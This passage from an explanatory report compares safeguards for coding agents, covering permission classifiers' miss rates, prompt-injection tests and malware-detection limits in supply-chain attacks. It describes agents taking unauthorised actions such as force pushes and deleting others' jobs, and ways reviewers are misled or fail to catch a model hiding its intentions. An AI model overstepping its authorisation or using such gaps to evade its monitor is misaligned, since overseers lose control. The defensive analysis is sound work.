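| Actions | Number | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

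The 17% figure is the most relevant of these to everyday use, but also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

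How useful these rates are depends on how often agents try something dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't report. The next table applies the rates to 10,000 actions, assuming first that 10 are dangerous and then that 100 are.

| Dangerous actions | Stages used | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Quick stage alone | 9 | 1 | 849 | 1% |
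| 10 | Both | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | Quick stage alone | 93 | 7 | 842 | 10% |
| 100 | Both | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

If 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, five in six alarms are false. These 40 false alarms are tolerable in auto mode because each one usually makes Claude retry once instead of interrupting the user. The quick stage alone would block about one action in 12.

False alarms hardly change between the two cases, but misses rise from about 2 to 17. A team whose agents often work near production systems can therefore expect more harm from the same classifier. The calculation also assumes the 52 test cases resemble the dangerous actions that team would see.

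Anthropic has changed both the model and the rules since March, so the March rates may not describe the current version. For example, the classifier used to block pushes to a repository's main branch and now allows them by default.

### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic published more evidence when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. It paid for the largest experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

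Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Neither blocked 110 of the commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the overall approval rate.

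The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing at stake, so a developer protecting a company's live database might do better. The planted commands were also more obvious than many overeager actions. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode does better than an inattentive person approving prompts, but it didn't compare auto mode with a careful reviewer.

Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Part of this gap could be because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

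Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against synthetic attacks in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the repository and its data. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't predict how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

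Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds.

The same attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with a similar feature called Auto-review, and in 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. Auto-review therefore seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The results are much weaker evidence of how the two companies' products compare, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to its own browser tools, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic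 says the results mainly measure the underlying models. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test. However, the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have put Claude at a disadvantage.

In late August, an outside researcher attacked Opus 5 in auto mode and succeeded in three or four of every five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The samples were very small.

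### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox and must ask before doing anything beyond the sandbox's limits. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user, but the limits stay the same. Claude Code's classifier can review a shell command whether or not it runs in a sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

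In OpenAI's April tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, but OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious. The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic used real cases rather than synthetic ones.

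OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it rejected may have been dangerous commands that tired users had approved, so 0.9% isn't quite a false-positive rate.

OpenAI warns that its testers misled the reviewer in some cases and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee. The reviewer also isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

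### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster that also holds similarly named jobs the user hasn't authorised it to touch. Others involve deleting stored files, deleting branches and restarting services. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the researchers' answer key, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81.0%.

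Much of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find, while Anthropic collected overeager actions from ordinary work. The researchers say the two figures are not directly comparable and do not contradict each other.

In 51 of the 115 misses, Claude edited a file in the project folder, so the classifier did not review the action. Such edits are usually easy to undo, but in this test the files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, and deleting a line counted as deleting the object. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%).

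The answer key may explain most of the remaining misses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Their checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions, respectively. But of the 143 actions the answer key counted as unauthorised, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for certain tickets, while the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. A human reviewer with the same information could easily have approved the deletion.

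Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to each request, such as which owner, project and environment the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Program | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
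| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its classifier gave different verdicts when it judged the same 24 actions again. Stating the limits had a far larger effect than that variation, and it helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. However, the sentence stating the limits came straight from the answer key, and a real user may leave out the one limit that matters.

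A stronger classifier did not remove the need for these limits. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another test, the number of authorised actions it blocked rose from 23 of 224 to 134.

The study is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the classifier. The researchers tested several models using a common procedure. Adding the results to the original requests did not reduce misses overall, but once the requests stated the limits, adding the results cut misses from 9% to 2%. For example, when the agent cancels a job by number, only an earlier result shows who owns the job. Yang and colleagues did not put prompt injections into the results, so they measured the benefit of showing them but not the risk that Anthropic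 was trying to avoid.

Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do, and it let some poorly authorised actions through because it rated the harm as limited. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky.

### When the user's request is harmful

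A user's permission is poor evidence of safety if the user wants something harmful. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive harmful requests along with harmless skills. In their example, a user asks a household robot to microwave a mobile phone. The agent refuses at first, but with a general skill for using appliances, it puts the phone in the microwave and starts the microwave.

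The researchers tested five models with and without skills. On average, the skills raised both the success rate on harmless tasks and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 10.3 percentage points. A scan of the skills would have found nothing wrong, because their instructions were legitimate and the harm came from the request.

Zhang and colleagues then added a guard that reads the request, the agent's earlier steps and each proposed tool call. If it blocks a call, the run ends. The table shows the results with the model Qwen3-30B:

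| Test | Unsafe runs, no skills | Unsafe runs, skills | Unsafe runs, skills and guard | Harmless tasks solved, no skills | Harmless tasks solved, skills | Harmless tasks solved, skills and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 71.3% | 86.7% | 44.0% | 62.2% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (online services) | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% | 69.2% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer use) | 53.8% | 66.2% | 20.0% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

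The guard prevented far more unsafe runs than the skills had added, but it also removed much of the skills' benefit on harmless tasks. On LPS-Bench, agents with skills and the guard solved barely more harmless tasks than agents with neither. Because the guard ends the run, a false alarm stops the agent from finishing a harmless task, whereas Claude in auto mode can try another way.

On LPS-Bench, the guard cut the share of harmful requests that the agent completed from 55.4% to 3.1%, but the agent still took at least one unsafe step in 20.0% of the runs.

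## Payloads that no check has seen before

The malicious TanStack releases had been on npm for more than four hours before OSV listed one of them. A guard that checked a release before then had to judge it without a record. Better scanners make fewer mistakes on unlisted releases, but there is a mathematical limit to how accurate they can get.

### Cohen's proof and Rice's theorem

In 1984 Fred Cohen, a pioneer of research on computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. A virus here is a program that infects other programs by adding a copy of itself to them. The proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) works by contradiction:

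1. Suppose a perfect checker exists, which takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself.
3. If the checker answers "virus", this program does nothing. If the checker answers "not a virus", the program infects other files.
4. Both answers are wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans gives a second proof that uses ordinary programs rather than one strange one. It starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for all programs. If someone adds a file-infecting step to the end of any harmless program, the new program infects something only if the original part finishes. A perfect virus checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so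 no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the result from viruses to every question about what a program does when it runs, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example is whether a script ever deletes a file outside the project. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A scanner can always tell whether a script contains a certain command, but the script may never run that command, or may do the same thing with different code.

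The theorem rules out a checker that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker that gives up any one of these properties is possible:

| What the checker gives up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Being right every time | An antivirus scanner | Some missed malware and some false alarms |
| Answering every time | A guard that refuses whatever it cannot clear | It blocks harmless programs too |
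| Accepting every program | A loader for files that contain only data | It can't run general-purpose code |

The second kind of guard can have a false-negative rate of zero. It might clear a short script because analysis shows that the script can only print text, and refuse a longer one because it can't fully analyze it. The longer script may still be safe. A guard that refused everything would also have a false-negative rate of zero, so a guard's usefulness depends on how much harmless software it can clear.

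As Evans points out, an ordinary scanner could still be correct nearly all the time, because the theorem proves only that it must fail on some program. Cohen notes that a scheme can be built to detect any particular virus, and that a virus can be built to get past any particular scheme.

Deciding what counts as harm may be a harder problem for a guard. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces ads in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the user wants, or a trade-off the user has accepted. Even a complete description of what the code does wouldn't show which it is.

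### Why familiar malware makes a test too easy

Many published tests overstate how well detectors catch new malware. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If researchers split a collection at random into training and test files, most families end up in both sets, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of its training files. In use, it also has to catch families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

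*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the difference with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It tested two well-known detectors, first with files from all three years mixed together, then with training files from 2014 and test files from 2015 and 2016.

| Detector | F1, years mixed | F1, trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones |
|---|---|---|
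| DREBIN | 91% | 58% |
| MaMaDroid | 83% | 32% |

The share of malware in the test affects the scores too. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, the date-ordered scores were 94% and 96%, and the decline seemed to vanish. Those scores mean little, since a detector that flagged every app would have scored 95%. The researchers also warn against taking the malware and the harmless apps from different years, because a detector can then learn to tell old apps from new ones.

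These detectors are now outdated, but the problem remains. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. For *EXE-Bench* (2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 detectors on Windows programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022. The best detector, which uses features chosen by experts, such as the functions a program imports, had an F1 score of 99% on the older programs and 78% on the later ones. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, also scored 99% on the older programs, so an ordinary test would have rated the two as equal, but it scored only 52% on the later ones.

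Time probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The later programs came from a different collection with only seven malware families, and their dates came from timestamps inside the files, which are easy to falsify. The researchers also never retrained the detectors, while an antivirus company updates its own.

Detectors built on language models have the same weakness. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) translated Windows programs back into readable code and had language models classify them. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot, but that model did notably worse on newer malware.

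### EMBER2024: files that every antivirus product missed

Newer malware is not always harder to detect, so a test of unfamiliar payloads needs files that are known to have escaped detection. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes such files. The dataset describes 3,238,315 Windows, Android and Linux programs and PDF documents that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024.

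The researchers looked up each file's scan results within a day of its submission and again at least 90 days later. None of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged 6,315 of the files at first, but five or more unrelated products did after a rescan at least 30 days later. The researchers call these files the challenge set.

They then trained a standard detector on files from the first 52 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware from the last 12 weeks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The next table compares that ordinary test with two harder ones, which used the same harmless files but different malware. The score, PR AUC, summarises what share of a detector's alarms are correct as it catches more of the malware. A perfect detector scores 1.

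| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of all test files | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training files | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The score fell from 0.997 to 0.572 partly because malware was much rarer in the third test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 in the first test and 0.02 in the third. But the detector scored much higher on new families, where malware was even rarer, so the challenge files are also harder to classify. The detector also made more mistakes when comparing one malicious file with one harmless file, a measure that rarity doesn't affect. It rated the harmless file as more suspicious about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time with the challenge set.

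Joyce and colleagues took the challenge files from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so the files' age can't be the main difficulty. More likely, the detector learned features that overlap with the clues antivirus products use, so a file that lacks one set tends to lack the other. This is a reason to be cautious about adding another scanner of the same type to a guard.

The challenge set doesn't show how often antivirus products miss malware, because the researchers themselves chose the numbers of files in the main dataset. It also leaves out the most successful malware, because the researchers labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it even in the later scan.

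An agent is more likely to meet scripts, packages and skills than the kinds of program in EMBER2024. There is less evidence on those, and it is no more encouraging. *The Devil Wears Markdown* set detection thresholds on one group of skills and tested them on another. With a language model, Cisco's scanner caught 85% of the malicious test skills and flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. Without the model, the same scanner caught more of the malicious skills and flagged fewer of the harmless ones. Few guards that judge an agent's actions have a published test of this kind. Claude Code's auto mode has one, which used attacks that Apollo Research had held back.

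### Malware written with language models

A language model can write the same malicious program again and again in different words, which weakens any check for familiar text. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much the versions differ in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a program that steals files, and kept only the versions that worked. When they told the model to avoid its earlier solutions, the versions varied so much that a standard method for grouping similar code left at least 88% of them ungrouped for three of the program's four parts. Each working program cost between $0.41 and $0.73.

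Even so, one signature matched every version, because the model never changed how the parts connected. This helps antivirus companies, which can often catch a whole family once they have samples of it. It helps less against the first attack, because the researchers found the common feature by analysing versions they already had.

In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write malicious scripts from step-by-step descriptions of real ones. They then ran the generated scripts in a sandbox and compared the suspicious events they caused with those caused by the originals. The generated scripts were often worded differently but mostly behaved the same way. For the median script, 84.5% of the events that either version caused were common to both, and 48.4% of the scripts caused exactly the same events as the original. Similar behaviour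 was to be expected, because the models were given descriptions of what the real malware did. The results show that new wording alone doesn't hide what a script does, but the study didn't test whether models can invent new kinds of attack.

Criminals and spies are already using these tools. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes an advanced malware framework that AI wrote almost entirely, probably under one person's direction. The company found it in December 2025 as a small group of unfamiliar Linux files. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, quotes Amazon as saying that generative AI is "already changing what malicious software packages look like".

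A guard can't use signs of AI authorship as a warning. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), AI's part in malware is often invisible in the finished program. Even if a guard could detect it, that wouldn't distinguish malware from harmless scripts, because most of the harmless scripts on a coding agent's computer also come from a language model.

### Running the file in a sandbox first

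If a file's wording changes more easily than its behaviour, it makes sense to watch what the file does. In a trial run, the guard copies the file to an isolated machine, starts it there and records which files it opens, which programs it launches and which addresses it contacts. The guard then decides whether the file may run on the user's computer. A trial run can expose a payload that the code assembles only while running, which a scanner reading the file might miss.

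A trial run takes much longer than reading the file. Hortea and colleagues cite surveys that found running suspicious code more reliable than static analysis but resource-intensive at scale. An agent that installs a package with dozens of dependencies would have to wait for the trial each time, unless the guard could reuse an earlier result for exactly the same files.

A trial run also shows only what happened during that run. The guard has to stop the run at some point, and Evans observes that for any number of steps a checker waits, some program takes one step more. A script may act only on a certain date or when it receives particular input. Some malware also hides its behaviour when it detects an analysis sandbox. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) uses a language model to write rules for exposing such malware.

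Code that fetches its payload later is especially hard to check. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found malware that requests new source code from Gemini while it is running. The guard may see the request and the returned code during a trial run, but Gemini could return different code the next time. If the guard blocks network access during the trial, many legitimate installers fail and a malicious one may reveal nothing, but allowing access lets unknown code contact unknown servers.

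Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. A compiler that builds a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition, even though this is a legitimate use. Cohen concluded that precise detection by behaviour is impossible too. As a compromise, Cohen suggested reporting actions that are rare in normal use, but noted that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

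Evans is more hopeful about watching a program during its real run and stopping any forbidden action it attempts. In theory this could work perfectly, because the monitor doesn't have to predict anything. This doesn't conflict with Cohen's argument, which is about recognising a virus rather than enforcing a rule. Someone still has to write a rule that blocks harmful actions without blocking useful programs. The monitor must also act before the harm is done, because a password can't be retrieved once it has left the computer.

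### Refusing unknown objects by default

A guard that blocks everything not on an approved list will block a payload that nobody has seen before, even if it can't detect that the payload is malicious. A waiting period applies the same rule temporarily, and restricted model loaders apply it to functions by letting a file call only approved ones.

An allowlist also blocks harmless new files until someone approves them. The strictest kind identifies each file by its hash, so every update, including security fixes, needs a new approval. Approving whole publishers avoids most of that work, but the guard then accepts files from whoever controls the publisher's account.

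For example, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was in the code editor Cursor's own marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The fuller Chinese edition, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), adds that the extension appeared under Anthropic's official account, that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default and that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. An Anthropic employee said that nobody had broken into the company's systems and that someone had misused access to Cursor's marketplace. By 2 November, neither company had explained how.

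A guard that approved software by publisher would have let this extension through. A guard that allowed only approved file hashes would have blocked it. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) mentions a replacement, version 2.1.314, which the second guard would also have blocked until someone approved it.

The rule also suits coding agents badly because their work is mostly writing and running new code, and every new script is unknown. Blocking all of these scripts would stop the agent from doing its job, but approving Python as a program would let any Python script run. A workable rule has to treat code differently depending on where it came from. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, blocks downloaded code but reads the scripts that Claude writes. Origin is an imperfect guide, though, because a web page can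 influence what the agent writes.

### Limiting what code can reach

Isolation reduces the damage from a wrong verdict. Evans describes a simple version that makes a program harmless without analysing it. Whenever the program tries to change a file, the system changes a temporary copy instead and deletes the copy afterwards. The program can't infect any lasting file, but it can't save a useful result either, so a practical sandbox has to let some changes through.

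Cohen (1984) had reached a similar conclusion about whole computer systems. A virus spreads from one user to another through a third, even if the first two share nothing directly. Only three kinds of system have a chance of withstanding this: those that limit how far such chains can go, those with no sharing, and those that can't run general programs. Cohen thought only the first kind was of practical interest.

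Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving an agent only the tools it needs for each step of a task. If an agent is adding up costs and then emailing the total, it should have a calculator but no email access during the first step. A prompt injection that arrives during the calculation then can't make the agent send an email. They also recommend fixing the plan before the agent reads outside material, running code in a sandbox and asking a person to approve irreversible actions such as payments.

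These limits make an agent less flexible. An agent with a fixed plan can't easily respond to something unexpected, and one without a network connection can't look up an error message. The burden may be moderate for coding, since most of the actions in OpenAI's example stayed inside the sandbox.

Isolation doesn't protect the things an agent needs access to for its task. Malware in a project folder can damage the project, and if the agent has the password for a company's server, the malware may have it too. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the head of a company. An attacker who controls the website can get malicious text into the email, even though they can't add a step to the agent's plan. Results also leave the sandbox eventually. A developer may run the finished program a week later on an ordinary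 computer, where the agent's limits no longer apply.

### The axios attack before and after execution

In the axios attack of 31 March 2026, the available evidence changed once the payload ran. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) reports that an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious releases. The releases added a dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, which downloaded a remote access trojan that lets an attacker control the computer.

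The security company Endor Labs reports that a first version of `plain-crypto-js` was published at 05:57 UTC on 30 March and the malicious version at 23:59, followed by the two bad axios releases at 00:21 and 01:00 on 31 March. According to Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*, the first version of the dependency was clean and served to give the package a history. It also reports that an automated scanner from the company Socket flagged the malicious version within six minutes, about a quarter of an hour before the first bad axios release.

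| Evidence | When it was available | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Axios had a new dependency | Before installation | Honest releases add dependencies too |
| The dependency's latest version was 22 minutes old when the first bad axios release appeared | Before installation | Every honest release is new at first |
| The dependency's name resembled `crypto-js` | Before installation | Many harmless packages have similar names |
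| GitHub had no matching axios release | Before installation | Some developers publish by hand |
| Socket had flagged the dependency | Before installation | A guard had to have access to the alert |
| The package downloaded and started another program | During installation | The malicious code was already running |
| The computer contacted the attacker's server | During installation and later | Data may already have left |
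| The malware left files elsewhere on the disk | After installation | Someone had to know where to look |
| The attacker had tricked a maintainer | After the maintainers investigated | It came too late for anyone affected |

Willison (2026) suggests the missing GitHub release as a useful warning sign in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*. The last row comes from the maintainers' own account, which Solar Designer (2026) summarises in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, describing an elaborate deception with impersonation and a fake Slack workspace.

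Some evidence also disappeared. The United Nations University warns that anyone who inspected the dependency's folder after the infection would have found a clean package with no installation script. npm's audit command would not have revealed the attack either. A guard that examined the folder only after installation could therefore have approved the package, which is a strong reason to check the downloaded archive before installation and record its hash.

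Suppose an agent had run `npm install` at 00:30 in a project that accepted any compatible version of axios. The command would have looked routine, and axios was a respected library. A guard that looked up each dependency could have asked the user about the 31-minute-old version of `plain-crypto-js`, and a guard that used Socket's alert could have blocked it. A trial run would probably have recorded the unexpected download.

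Refusing anything new would have stopped the attack without any of this evidence. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* notes that projects were safe if they had a saved lock file and installed with `npm ci`. For an agent without a lock file, a sandbox that allowed connections only to npm should have kept the installation script from fetching the trojan. The script would still have run, with access to any files and passwords in the sandbox.
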